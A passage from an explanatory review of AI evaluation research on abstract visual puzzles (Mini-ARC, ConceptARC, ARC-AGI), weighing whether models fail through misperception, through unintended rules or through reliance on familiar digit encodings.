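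Separate descriptions matter because a model that saw an input and its output together could describe the change between them. For the red-bar puzzle, it might write that the bar slides right until it touches the blue cell, which is the rule. A model that sees only the input can report a red bar three cells tall and a blue cell to its right, but the input doesn't show that anything will move, so finding the rule is left for the second stage.

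Wang and colleagues used three benchmarks. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. Bongard-LOGO shows one set of line drawings that share a concept and another set that lack it, and asks which set a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows which objects are present when a board lights up, and asks whether other combinations would light it, would not, or leave the matter undetermined. The same model did both stages, and the success rates in percent were:

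| Benchmark | Model | One stage | Two stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

The gains are similar in percentage points but start from very different levels. Random guessing would get half of the Bongard-LOGO questions right, so 62% is only 12 points above chance.

On ACRE, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, do the reasoning. This combination scored 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone and 34.5% for LLaVA-1.5 with its own descriptions. Better descriptions closed most of the gap, so LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning that ACRE requires once it had a good account of the pictures.

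Both models are old, so their reading errors are weak evidence about current systems. In the test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro copied every 6 by 6 grid exactly, so misreading probably causes a much smaller share of failures on small grids today.

### Sorting failures by their first mistake

To see why the scores rose, Wang and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 tasks. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. The table counts misread demonstrations and misread test inputs together as perception errors, and wrong rules and wrongly applied rules together as reasoning errors:

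| Benchmark and method | Solved | Perception error first | Reasoning error first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ARC, one stage | 6 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, two stages | 13 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, one stage | 62 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, two stages | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, one stage | 12 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, two stages | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, descriptions by GPT-4o | 41 | 0 | 9 |

On Mini-ARC, 39 of the 44 one-stage failures began with a misread image. Wang and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck and that scores on such benchmarks may make models' reasoning look weaker than it is.

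Counting only the earliest error hides any later reasoning fault. If a model misreads a grid, the count doesn't show whether it would have found the rule after reading the grid correctly. The two-stage results reveal some of these faults. On Mini-ARC, perception failures fell by 15, but solved tasks rose by only 7 because reasoning failures rose by 8. Over the three benchmarks, with each model using its own descriptions, perception failures fell by 41, solved tasks rose by 24 and reasoning failures rose by 17. Roughly two fifths of the perception failures that disappeared gave way to reasoning failures, although these are net changes and some tasks may have moved in other directions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that early errors carry over into later steps, and report that some perception errors turned into reasoning errors in the two-stage runs.

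We can use the same counts to estimate roughly how GPT-4o would do with perfect perception. In the one-stage sample from Mini-ARC, it solved 6 of the 11 tasks with no recorded perception error. With two stages, it solved 13 of 26. If the misread tasks were no harder than the others, GPT-4o would have solved about half of Mini-ARC with perfect perception. That is far above 8%, so perception was a major obstacle, but GPT-4o would still have failed about half of the tasks. In the full test, it failed about 80% of them even with the descriptions.

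### Other explanations for the gain

A description that names objects may supply part of the concept, much as an object list can. Wang and colleagues included objects on purpose, to give the model what people get from a glance. They argue that the rule is still as hard to infer, because each description draws on only one image, and that it may even be slightly harder, because the model has more information to sort through.

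That answer works better for some of the benchmarks than for others. A Mini-ARC rule is about how the input changes into the output, so a description of one grid can't contain the rule, although it can group the cells helpfully. In ACRE, a list of the objects present doesn't show which of them light the board. In Bongard-LOGO, however, the concept is a property of each drawing in the positive set. If the concept were symmetry, every positive drawing could be described as symmetrical, which would leave little to infer. The gain on Bongard-LOGO is therefore the weakest evidence of the three.

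Separate calls may also help a model that can already read the images. Evidence for this comes from *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), in which another team tested five small models on questions about charts, such as the sum of two bars. In three separate tests, each model had to read the two values from the chart, answer the question from the correct values without the chart, and answer directly from the chart. Between 40.2% and 75.6% of the wrong direct answers were on questions where the same model had passed both of the other tests.

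When each model first read the values and then used its own readings in a separate call, accuracy rose by 11.6 to 25 points. Wang and colleagues had gained 11 to 12.5 points with their pipeline and credited all of it to better perception. Using separate calls seems to matter, because telling Qwen3.5, one of the chart models, to write down the values first within a single call raised its accuracy by only one point, compared with 25 for two calls.

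These questions came from a template and were about charts rather than grid puzzles. On 443 human-written questions, such failures made up only 23% and 13% of the direct errors of the two models tested. GPT-4o did misread grids in its reasoning on Mini-ARC, but it may have been able to read many of them one at a time and misread them only when it had to handle a whole puzzle in one call.

### Correct answers from misread images

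People usually look for perception errors only in wrong answers, but Kanade and Ganu (2026) also checked correct ones in *Do You See Me*. For each of 150 picture puzzles like those in IQ tests, they wrote a perception question, such as how many triangles the figure contains. Models answered the two separately, and sometimes got the puzzle right but the perception question wrong.

Kanade and Ganu then examined the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best-performing model on these puzzles. Among its correct answers, 29% had a perception error in the reasoning, and only 54.8% had no errors of any kind. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model read the picture correctly. The set of puzzles is small and the model dates from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for other tests.

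Some question formats make it easier for a model to answer correctly despite misreading the picture. When Kanade and Ganu turned an open question about shapes into a multiple-choice one, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 41.8% on the same pictures. ARC's exact-match scoring makes lucky answers less likely, but a model may still answer correctly after misreading a cell in a demonstration.

This also weakens the case for blaming a wrong answer on its earliest error. If many correct answers contain perception errors, some perception errors in wrong answers must be harmless too, and a later mistake may have caused the failure. Sorting wrong answers by their first mistake attributes all such failures to perception.

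Kanade and Ganu also built a larger test of perception alone, with 2,612 questions. People averaged 95.8%. On questions about how objects are arranged in a flat grid, people scored 93.3% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 54.3%.

### Supplying the exact contents

A better way to find out whether misreading caused a failure is to give the model the grid's exact contents and see if it still fails. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) did this with counting questions about diagrams, such as grids of points with lines between neighbours. The model had to write out the diagram before answering, and a control condition replaced the picture with an exact text description.

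Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 144 wrong answers, 115 of them after a perfect transcription. It also failed the other 29 questions when it received the exact text, so correct reading alone would not have corrected those answers. Sorting errors by the first mistake would still attribute them to perception. In a larger run, where the model answered from a single transcription of each image, 389 errors came from calculation alone, 23 from both calculation and misreading, and only one from misreading alone.

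This is nearly the reverse of the Mini-ARC result. The model is much newer than GPT-4o, and it correctly transcribed every black-and-white grid in the main test, from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 cells. The questions also leave far more room for calculation errors than ARC's do. Some require counting the ways to connect all the points with lines without forming a loop, and the answer can run into the millions. The share of failures due to perception depends on how hard each step is for the model tested, so a figure such as 80% from one benchmark doesn't apply to another.

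Once the model could write programs to do the counting, reading again became the main obstacle on larger drawings, which had 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 points. Its programs solved 57 of 60 problems when it wrote them from the exact text, but only 6 when it wrote them directly from the image. In one set of readings, the model missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal lines but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones. When Liu rotated the image by 90 degrees, the model missed the lines that were now horizontal.

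The model transcribed 86 of 96 drawings exactly when it read each one a second time from a rotated copy, with a close-up wherever the two readings disagreed. With the same upright image for both readings, it transcribed only 57 exactly, because it mostly missed the same lines both times.

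## Does the rule a model states show whether it found the concept?

Asking a model to state the rule as well as produce the output grid helps separate a failure to find the rule from a failure to apply it. Beger and colleagues did this in a study first posted in October 2025 and last revised in October 2026. They found that models given the grids as text often produced the right grid from a rule that missed the concept, while models given images often stated the right rule but then produced the wrong grid.

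### Puzzles built around concepts

To judge whether a rule captures the concept, the annotators need to know the concept. In ConceptARC they do, because each puzzle belongs to one of 16 concepts. Some are spatial relations, and others are operations such as "copy", "count", "clean up" and "extend to boundary". Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, made ten puzzles for each concept by hand, with three test inputs per puzzle. Beger and colleagues count each of the 480 test inputs as a task.

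The ten puzzles in a group use the concept in different ways. In one puzzle about sameness, the output keeps only objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps only lines with the same orientation. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the output shows both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they differ. Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a solver can get a few puzzles right by a trick, for example because the correct output is a copy of the input. But the same trick is unlikely to work on most of the group.

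### Intended, unintended and incorrect rules

Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model received the demonstrations and a test input, either as digits or as pictures, and had to return a rule and an output grid. In some runs, the models could also write and run Python.

Annotators then labeled each rule as intended if it explained the demonstrations using the designers' concept, unintended if it explained them using some other feature, and incorrect if it didn't explain them.

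In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead gave a rule that sorted the shapes by size and by the numbers that stand for their colours. Such a rule can fit the demonstrations by coincidence, as these invented grids show:

| Position | Demonstration | New grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Blue (1), 4 cells | Red (2), 6 cells |
| Middle | Red (2), 6 cells | Blue (1), 4 cells |
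| Bottom | Green (3), 9 cells | Green (3), 9 cells |

Removing the top and bottom objects leaves the red shape in the demonstration and the blue shape in the new grid. Sorting the shapes by size and colour number, then keeping the middle one, also leaves the red shape in the demonstration, but it wrongly leaves the red shape in the new grid too.

One annotator labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the team discussed any rule they disagreed about. To measure reliability, four annotators independently labelled 192 rules, one from each model and one from a person for each of 48 test cases. Any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

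*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.70, and two annotators disagreed about roughly one rule in seven, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the rules. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing hundreds of rules at a time, but the label on any single rule is less certain.

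### Accuracy from text and from images

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with one attempt:

| Model and setting | Text | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, low effort | 68.3 | 6.5 |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1 | 5.6 |
| o3, low effort, Python | 67.9 | 18.2 |
| o3, medium effort, Python | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 |
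| Claude Sonnet 4, Python | 55.0 | 6.9 |

People, who worked from pictures, got 73% right on their first attempt. By this measure, o3 did slightly better than people when given text and far worse when given images.

Some of the failures were due to formatting rather than reasoning. Claude often wrote a correct grid in a layout the prompt hadn't asked for, for example with brackets around the rows. When Beger and colleagues accepted such answers, Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%. The same change raised o3's text scores by about one point at most and didn't raise Gemini's.

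### Right grids from the wrong rules

For the comparison between models, the annotators labelled the rules from the runs with Python, at medium effort for o3. These are the counts for o3, calculated from the published percentages:

| Rule | Text, right grid | Text, wrong grid | Images, right grid | Images, wrong grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 98 | 94 |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 27 | 62 |
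| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 15 | 156 |
| Missing or unclear | 0 | 3 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 363 | 117 | 140 | 340 |

Of the 363 correct grids that o3 produced from text, 99 (about 27%) came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

An incorrect rule can still produce a correct grid when a puzzle has few plausible outputs. In one "horizontal and vertical" puzzle, the only plausible outputs have a cyan line either along the top or down the right-hand side, and the correct one depends on how the parts of a coloured shape are oriented. o3's rule ignored orientation and looked for cyan cells already in the grid, and a rule like that will be right about half the time.

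Models can also rank differently by accuracy than by how often they state the intended rule. When tasks were given as text, o3 stated the intended rule on 275 tasks and Claude on 276, although o3 solved 99 more tasks. Claude gave a wrong grid on 64 of the tasks where it had stated the intended rule, compared with 11 for o3. Some of those grids were probably correct but in the wrong layout. Text accuracy therefore overstated o3's ability to find concepts, but not Claude's, because Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid.

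### Right rules with the wrong grids

With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 192 tasks (40.0%) and produced the right grid on 140 (29.2%). This 10.8-point gap (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 15.5) is well beyond chance. The gap was 7.5 points for Claude and 17.7 for Gemini.

The gap understates how often only one of the rule and the grid was right, because the two kinds of mismatch partly cancel. o3 failed 94 tasks after stating the intended rule and solved 42 without stating it. When it stated the intended rule, it produced the right grid 96% of the time from text but only 51% of the time from images.

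For text, the hard part was finding the intended rule, and o3 rarely failed to apply it once found. *MatheMagic* (2025) similarly reports that, on arithmetic problems with altered rules, models had more trouble identifying the rule than applying the one they had stated. For images, much of the trouble came after the rule had been found. The annotators saw signs of misreading in 49% of o3's image answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Typical signs were a grid of the wrong size, objects slightly out of place and colours matched to the wrong numbers. Many of these failures may therefore be errors in perception rather than in applying the rule.

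The gap between stating the intended rule and solving the task was wider when o3 ran without Python. It stated the rule on 146 image tasks but solved only 27. With Python, it stated the rule on about a third more tasks and solved five times as many. Beger and colleagues think o3 used computer-vision libraries to read the pictures. If so, most of the improvement came from reading the grids and writing the answers more accurately, and less from understanding more concepts.

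### The size of the output

The amount a solver has to write may also matter. In many "count" puzzles, the output is a single short row or column that shows how many shapes, colours or corners the input contains. In a "clean up" puzzle, the solver removes stray cells and has to reproduce everything else. The table gives accuracy on the 30 tasks for each concept, in the runs with Python:

| Concept and format | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People (pictures) |
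| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count, text | 80.0 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 61 |
| Clean up, text | 46.7 | 23.3 | 46.7 | 89 |
| Count, images | 53.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 61 |
| Clean up, images | 23.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 89 |

When given the tasks as text, all three models beat people if the output was short but did far worse than people if it was a whole grid. Beger and colleagues take this as a strong sign that models struggle to produce complex grids. This is plausible, since even a small chance of error in each cell adds up over a whole grid.

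People also had an easier way to enter their answers. Some mentioned a copy button when they described their solutions, which presumably let them copy the whole input and then erase the noise, while a model had to write out every cell. Part of the human advantage on "clean up" may therefore come from the interface.

Output size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also had trouble finding the "clean up" rules. For "clean up", 52% of their text rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of about 30% across concepts. In one case, o3 recoloured each cell to match the majority of its four neighbours, without distinguishing the objects from the noise around them.

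*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) provides another way to check, with 1,600 new program-generated puzzles for the same 16 concepts. In its "count" puzzles, the answer is a set of coloured bars or stripes drawn over the input grid, so the solver has to reproduce the grid as well. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 91% of the original "count" tasks and 33% of the new ones. Its average over all concepts fell much less, from 87% to 63%.

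That would be expected if short outputs had made the original "count" puzzles easy, but output size can't be the only reason the new ones were so hard. The same model solved 59% of the new "clean up" tasks and 81% of the new "extend to boundary" tasks, which also require reproducing most of the input. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that drawing the count over the grid may be more complex and less common in training data. They also can't rule out that the models had trained on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023.

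### Does the stated rule explain the answer?

All of this assumes that the model used the rule it stated. Reasoning models work through a puzzle before they answer, so the rule could be a neat description composed afterwards. To check, Beger and colleagues judged whether each rule described its accompanying grid. It did in 92% to 98% of cases for text and 94% to 97% for images, excluding unclear rules and badly formatted grids.

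The standard for a match between rule and grid must have been fairly loose. On 94 image tasks, about a fifth of the total, o3 stated the intended rule but gave a wrong grid. Following that rule exactly would have produced the right grid, so all 94 would have been mismatches under a strict standard. The annotators seem to have accepted a grid if it followed the rule apart from some misread or misplaced cells. Even a perfect match would show only that the rule describes the grid, because the model could have reached the grid in some other way and then described it accurately.

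The rules a model states seem to be somewhat informative about how it behaves. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested rule learning in text games and found that models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently. The rank correlation between the two was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people, where 1 means the rankings match exactly.

If a model states the rule as a program, researchers can test it more strictly by running it. Chen and colleagues used programs in their own solver because rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous or inconsistent. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell had newer models write a program for each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, then ran each program on hundreds of further examples of the same rule. GPT-5.4 produced the right grid on 84% of the tasks and a correct program on 74%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 88% and 67%, and on 50 new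 handmade tasks they fell to 64% and 25%. But Kimi K2.5 did about equally well on both measures for the training tasks. A correct program is also harder to produce than a single correct grid, because it has to work on every example.

Models that wrote a correct program didn't always behave as if they knew the rule. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed them the demonstrations again and asked for a new input-output pair that followed the same rule. By the published counts, models with a correct program got this wrong in 16% of cases on the training tasks and 40% on the new ones. Each prompt started afresh, so the models had to infer the rule again and may not have inferred the same one.

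Repeated runs of the ConceptARC test show similar variation. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the text tasks three times, without Python. The overall percentages stayed about the same, but the rule got the same label in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the tasks. Some of that variation probably comes from the labelling, since annotators sometimes disagree about the same rule.

A single unintended rule is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't find the concept. In the text run with Python and medium effort, o3 stated the intended rule on 57% of the tasks. Across all of its text runs, with different effort and tool settings, it stated the intended rule at least once on 86%, so it could find most of the concepts even though it often stated a different rule.

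One correct grid is also weak evidence that a model has a reliable grasp of the rule. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their new puzzles ten test inputs. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test input on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

They also looked for concepts in Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity rather than in what it wrote. They recorded this activity just after the model had processed the demonstrations and measured whether puzzles of the same kind produced similar patterns. At the layer where the grouping was clearest, a puzzle was closer to one with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving, than to one with a different operation 73% of the time. For ConceptARC's own concepts the figure was 64%, where chance would give 50%. The model seems to group puzzles more by what the solver has to do than by the designers' categories. This doesn't show that it misses the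 concepts, because a solver can understand two puzzles about "inside" without treating them as alike. It also doesn't show that the model uses these patterns to solve the puzzles.

### How solid is the comparison with people?

The human figure of 7% is uncertain because about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids were unclear, unresponsive or otherwise impossible to classify. Leaving these out raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely because an unhelpful answer, such as a description of which buttons to press, doesn't mean that the person missed the concept. But the true gap between o3 and people could be noticeably smaller than 27% against 7%.

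The way Moskvichev and colleagues selected participants may also have made the human results look better. They excluded 55 of the original 482 participants for giving empty or nonsensical explanations, and another 12 for failing the easiest puzzles. This was reasonable, because online participants can save time by not trying. But it means the human rules come from people who were willing and able to explain themselves, while the models were not screened this way.

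The study also has no human rules for wrong grids, because participants explained their solution only after getting it right. The table above therefore can't be filled in for people. However, Moskvichev and colleagues examined a sample of people's wrong grids. Many were careless slips, blank grids from people who had given up, or near misses. For example, one person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original. With three attempts, people solved about 91% of the tasks, compared with 73% on the first attempt. This suggests that people who failed at first often already had the concept or could find it with another try.

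Researchers can also work backwards from a wrong grid to the rule that produced it. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a search for programs that reproduce 6,261 different wrong answers people gave to ARC-AGI-1 tasks, after filtering out answers that looked like procedural slips. Several programs usually fit each answer, so the method narrows down what a person may have been thinking but doesn't determine it.

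When describing their rules, people also used words such as "object", "shape" and "line" more often than the models did, while the models more often used "cell", "row", "column" and "value". Beger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models rely less on objects. But the people were given pictures and the models were given rows of digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would also write about cells and values.

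### A missed concept or another solution?

One could object that an unintended rule isn't a mistake, because it explains the demonstrations, which is what the prompt asks for. The demonstrations don't reveal which concept the designer had in mind, and when the colours are given as numbers, their numerical order is part of the input.

Even designers can disagree about a puzzle's rule. The *PotARCin* paper discusses an ARC task with 3 by 3 grids in which each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's colour. One research team wrote a program that generates more 3 by 3 examples. Another team's program also generates wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and chooses the colour according to which region contains the grey cell. Both versions fit the original demonstrations. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on the broader versions of the tasks,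 only about 3% passed. They don't blame the models, because a solver would have little reason to infer the broader rule.

Some unintended rules come close to the intended concept. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Connection to the edge is a reasonable way to define "outside", but the rule isn't quite equivalent to the concept. If a solid 3 by 3 magenta block were in open space, applying the rule once would leave its centre magenta, because that cell touches only magenta cells.

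Other rules depend on a coincidence. In an "above and below" puzzle, o3 selected the colour with the largest number, which happened to be the right colour in both demonstrations. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That worked for the demonstrations and would have worked for all the puzzle's test inputs, so checking its answers on them would not have revealed the problem.

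If unintended rules were only different ways of describing the same transformation, they should lead to the right grid about as often as intended ones. The published percentages allow this comparison for the text runs with Python:

| Model | Right grids with an intended rule | Right grids with an unintended rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

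Unintended rules did much worse, although they had all fitted the demonstrations. Part of the gap may arise because models state more unintended rules on harder puzzles, and because complicated rules are harder to carry out. But the gap was about 40 points in all three models, which suggests that many of these rules themselves failed on the new grid. When o3 worked from text, unintended rules accounted for 61 of its 117 wrong answers, more than incorrect rules did.

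Some unintended rules do succeed, and Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be valuable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. They object to treating a high ARC score as proof of humanlike abstraction. A rule based on the order of colour numbers may solve the puzzle as printed, but it would fail if someone renumbered the colours, which a person looking at the picture wouldn't notice.

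## Has a model learned the usual format instead of the concept?

One way to test whether a model relies on the usual digit codes for colours is to replace them with other symbols and leave the rest of the puzzle unchanged. A lower score would show that the model relies on the digits in some way. It might use them as a shortcut in place of a concept it lacks, or it might have the concept but be less practised at reading and writing the new symbols.

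### How exposure can inflate a score

A model that has trained on many ARC-like grids has general practice with rows of digits, and it may also have learned patterns that hold only for ARC's digits, such as 0 usually being the background. Both can raise its score on the usual encoding and can stop helping when the symbols change.

Let *K* be the share of tasks that a model solves with digits in a way that doesn't depend on what it knows about particular digits. Let *F* be the further share that it solves only because of such knowledge. Let *C* be the part of *K* that it loses with new symbols because it handles them less reliably. Then:

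*score with digits* = *K* + *F*

*score with symbols* = *K* − *C*

The drop is *F* + *C*, but the two scores aren't enough to work out the size of each. Suppose two models both fall from 80% to 65%. One has *F* = 15 and *C* = 0, so the usual encoding made its score too high and 65% is the fairer figure. The other has *F* = 0 and *C* = 15, so the new encoding made its score too low and 80% is the fairer figure. Real models probably have some of each.

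*K* isn't quite the same as understanding the concept, either. Some unintended rules, such as Claude's rule about which shape fills the smallest share of its bounding box, don't involve the digits at all, so they would work equally well with any symbols. A model can therefore keep its whole score on this test without understanding the concept.

### Gemini's colour names

Gemini 3 Deep Think's prompt didn't supply ARC's colour names. The evidence that the model knew them anyway is one line of its reasoning, which *ARC-AGI-3* quotes: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid".

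Gemini almost certainly learned ARC's colour scheme in training. A model that picked two different names at random from ARC's ten colours would get both right one time in 90. Gemini's answers also don't match the standard colour numbering for text terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

That doesn't prove that Gemini had trained on many puzzles, because a model could also learn the colour scheme from a paper that describes it. The prompt printed in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025), for example, lists every colour from 0 for black to 9 for brown. The line also doesn't show that Gemini had seen the puzzle it was solving, because the Foundation uses private tasks for official scoring.

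The Foundation's worry about training on huge numbers of similar puzzles applies even without leaks. If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on enough puzzles of the same kind can do well on the private set with little need to adapt. ARC Prize (2025) was unsure how much such training had helped the scores. Finding out would require comparing a model's scores with and without the familiar digits.

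Knowing the colours might even lead a model towards the intended concept. "A magenta square on green" describes a picture the way a person would, while "a block of 6s among 3s" suggests arithmetic. If colour names help in that way, exposure works partly by improving reasoning, although the improvement would still disappear with unfamiliar symbols.

### GPT-5.2 with symbols instead of digits

Beger and colleagues compared the two encodings on GPT-5.2 after noticing how many of the models' rules used the colour codes as numbers. They replaced 0 with !, 1 with ?, 2 with &, and so on, using the same ten symbols for every puzzle. The red-bar puzzle would look like this:

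```
Input            Output

! ! ! ! !        ! ! ! ! !
! & ! ! !        ! ! ! & !
! & ! ! ?        ! ! ! & ?
! & ! ! !        ! ! ! & !
! ! ! ! !        ! ! ! ! !
```

GPT-5.2 attempted the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 twice in each encoding, at medium reasoning effort. The last column divides the score with symbols by the score with digits:

| Test | Digits (%) | Symbols (%) | Drop in points | Share of the score that survived |
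| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2 | 63.2 | 14.0 | 82% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8 | 67.1 | 13.7 | 83% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 57% |

On ARC-AGI-1, two runs with the same encoding differed by less than 4 points, so a 14-point drop is clearly more than noise. The ARC-AGI-2 result is less precise because that set has only 120 tasks. The average drop is about nine tasks, and the two symbol runs differ by four. The loss is probably real, but the share of the original score that remained could easily be 60% or 75%.

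Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the numerical encoding, so that the usual scores overestimate the models' more general abilities. They call the experiment preliminary. It covers one model, one prompt and one set of symbols, and newer models have since scored higher than GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks.

The results show that the usual score depends partly on the digits, but about four fifths of GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't. In the formula, *K* is between 65% and 79% on ARC-AGI-1, and between 15% and 23% on ARC-AGI-2. If GPT-5.2 had only memorised patterns of digits, its score should have fallen much further.

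Even the score with symbols may depend partly on the old format. A reasoning model can translate the symbols into digits in its working, solve the puzzle in that form and translate the answer back. It wouldn't be given the digit that each symbol replaced, but it could guess that the most common symbol was 0. These puzzles are also public, so a model that had memorised one might recognise it even with the symbols.

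Scores on ARC-AGI-2 fell by a larger share, about a third on average, possibly because its tasks need more steps. If a change of symbols left a model with 82% of its former success on each of two steps, it would keep only 67% of its success on a task that needed both. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the steps separately, but it shows that the larger loss doesn't necessarily indicate more memorisation.

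### Other explanations and how to test them

Replacing digits with punctuation changes several things at once. It removes each digit's learned meaning, such as 3 for green, and the numerical order that some rules rely on. It may also change how the text divides into tokens, because tokenizers often have single tokens for runs such as ## or //, which are common in program code. Separators between the cells would prevent most of this merging. The symbols also have meanings of their own, such as # starting a comment in Python.

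Each explanation calls for a different control:

| Possible cause of the drop | Control that would isolate it | Run on GPT-5.2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned meanings of particular digits | Shuffle the ten digits among themselves | No |
| Loss of numerical order | Keep the digits, but state in the prompt that they are labels without order | No |
| Different tokenisation | Use symbols that are one token each, with the same separators as the digits | No |
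| Associations of particular symbols | Repeat the test with many random sets of symbols | No |
| Lack of practice with the new symbols | Give practice on puzzles about other concepts | No |

The digit shuffle would be especially useful because it is easy to run and changes so little. Every 2 in a puzzle might become a 7 and every 7 a 4, in both the demonstrations and the test grid. The text would have the same characters, the same layout and probably the same number of tokens. If GPT-5.2 then scored about 65% on ARC-AGI-1, the learned meanings of the digits could account for the whole drop. If it scored about 79%, the change to punctuation would be the cause. Researchers have similarly shuffled the alphabet in letter-string puzzles, but nobody seems to have published a digit-shuffle test of a leading model on ARC.

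Shuffling the digits would also change which numerical coincidences appear. When o3 chose the colour with the largest number, that rule happened to fit both demonstrations. With shuffled digits it probably wouldn't, and the model might then find the intended rule. Shuffling would create new coincidences in other puzzles, so it would be best to average over many shuffles.

Some puzzles also depend on particular colours. The method in *TraceViT* (2026) recolours ARC-AGI-2 examples to create training data. It allows no recolouring for 80 of 500 tasks and keeps at least one colour fixed in 324, because a colour may be part of the rule. For example, a grey line might mark the axis of a reflection. This matters less when the whole puzzle is recoloured consistently, since the demonstrations then show the axis in its new colour. But a solver may still lose the help of conventions shared across puzzles,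 such as black for empty space.

Shuffling colours wouldn't test some specialised models much, because they are trained on shuffled colours. The small networks in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) train on 1,000 versions of each puzzle, which combine rotations and reflections with random swaps of the ten colours, so they can't rely on the digit 3 always having the same role. Their scores on shuffled digits would show that this training had worked, but not how a language model without it represents colours.

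### Random tokens in 2023

Researchers had tried replacing the digits well before GPT-5.2. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) represented the ten colours with random tokens from a model's vocabulary. In one such alphabet, 8 became "falls", 6 became "+#" and 9 became "Chev". OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 of the 800 public ARC tasks with digits, and an average of 44 with five random alphabets. It kept about 52% of its score, compared with 82% for GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1, although the models, prompts, symbols and task sets all differ.

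Mirchandani and colleagues found that tokenisation was a serious problem, and they largely removed it by using a single token for each grid cell. An earlier benchmark wrote ARC grids without spaces, and many models scored close to zero on it. When a tokeniser merges pairs of digits, 8686 becomes one token repeated and 7979 becomes a different, unrelated token repeated, so the pattern they share, two alternating colours, is lost.

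They also ran the test on new puzzles. A program generated short sequences of symbols and rules for rearranging them, such as reversing a sequence or swapping two parts. The model can't have memorised these puzzles, and numerical order has no role in the rules. Yet text-davinci-003's score fell from 75% with digits to 58% with random tokens. So unfamiliar symbols can lower a model's score by about a quarter even if it never trained on the test. GPT-5.2's drop could have the same cause, so it doesn't prove overfitting to ARC.

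A model can sometimes follow a very simple pattern in symbols it has not seen before. Mirchandani and colleagues created 100 new token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, and gave them to an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. After 5 to 20 examples, the model had to pick the symbol that occurred only once in a group of three. It did about as well as with real tokens when the new embeddings had the same average and spread as the real ones, but worse when they had twice the spread. This task is far easier than writing an ARC grid.

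### When the choice of labels matters

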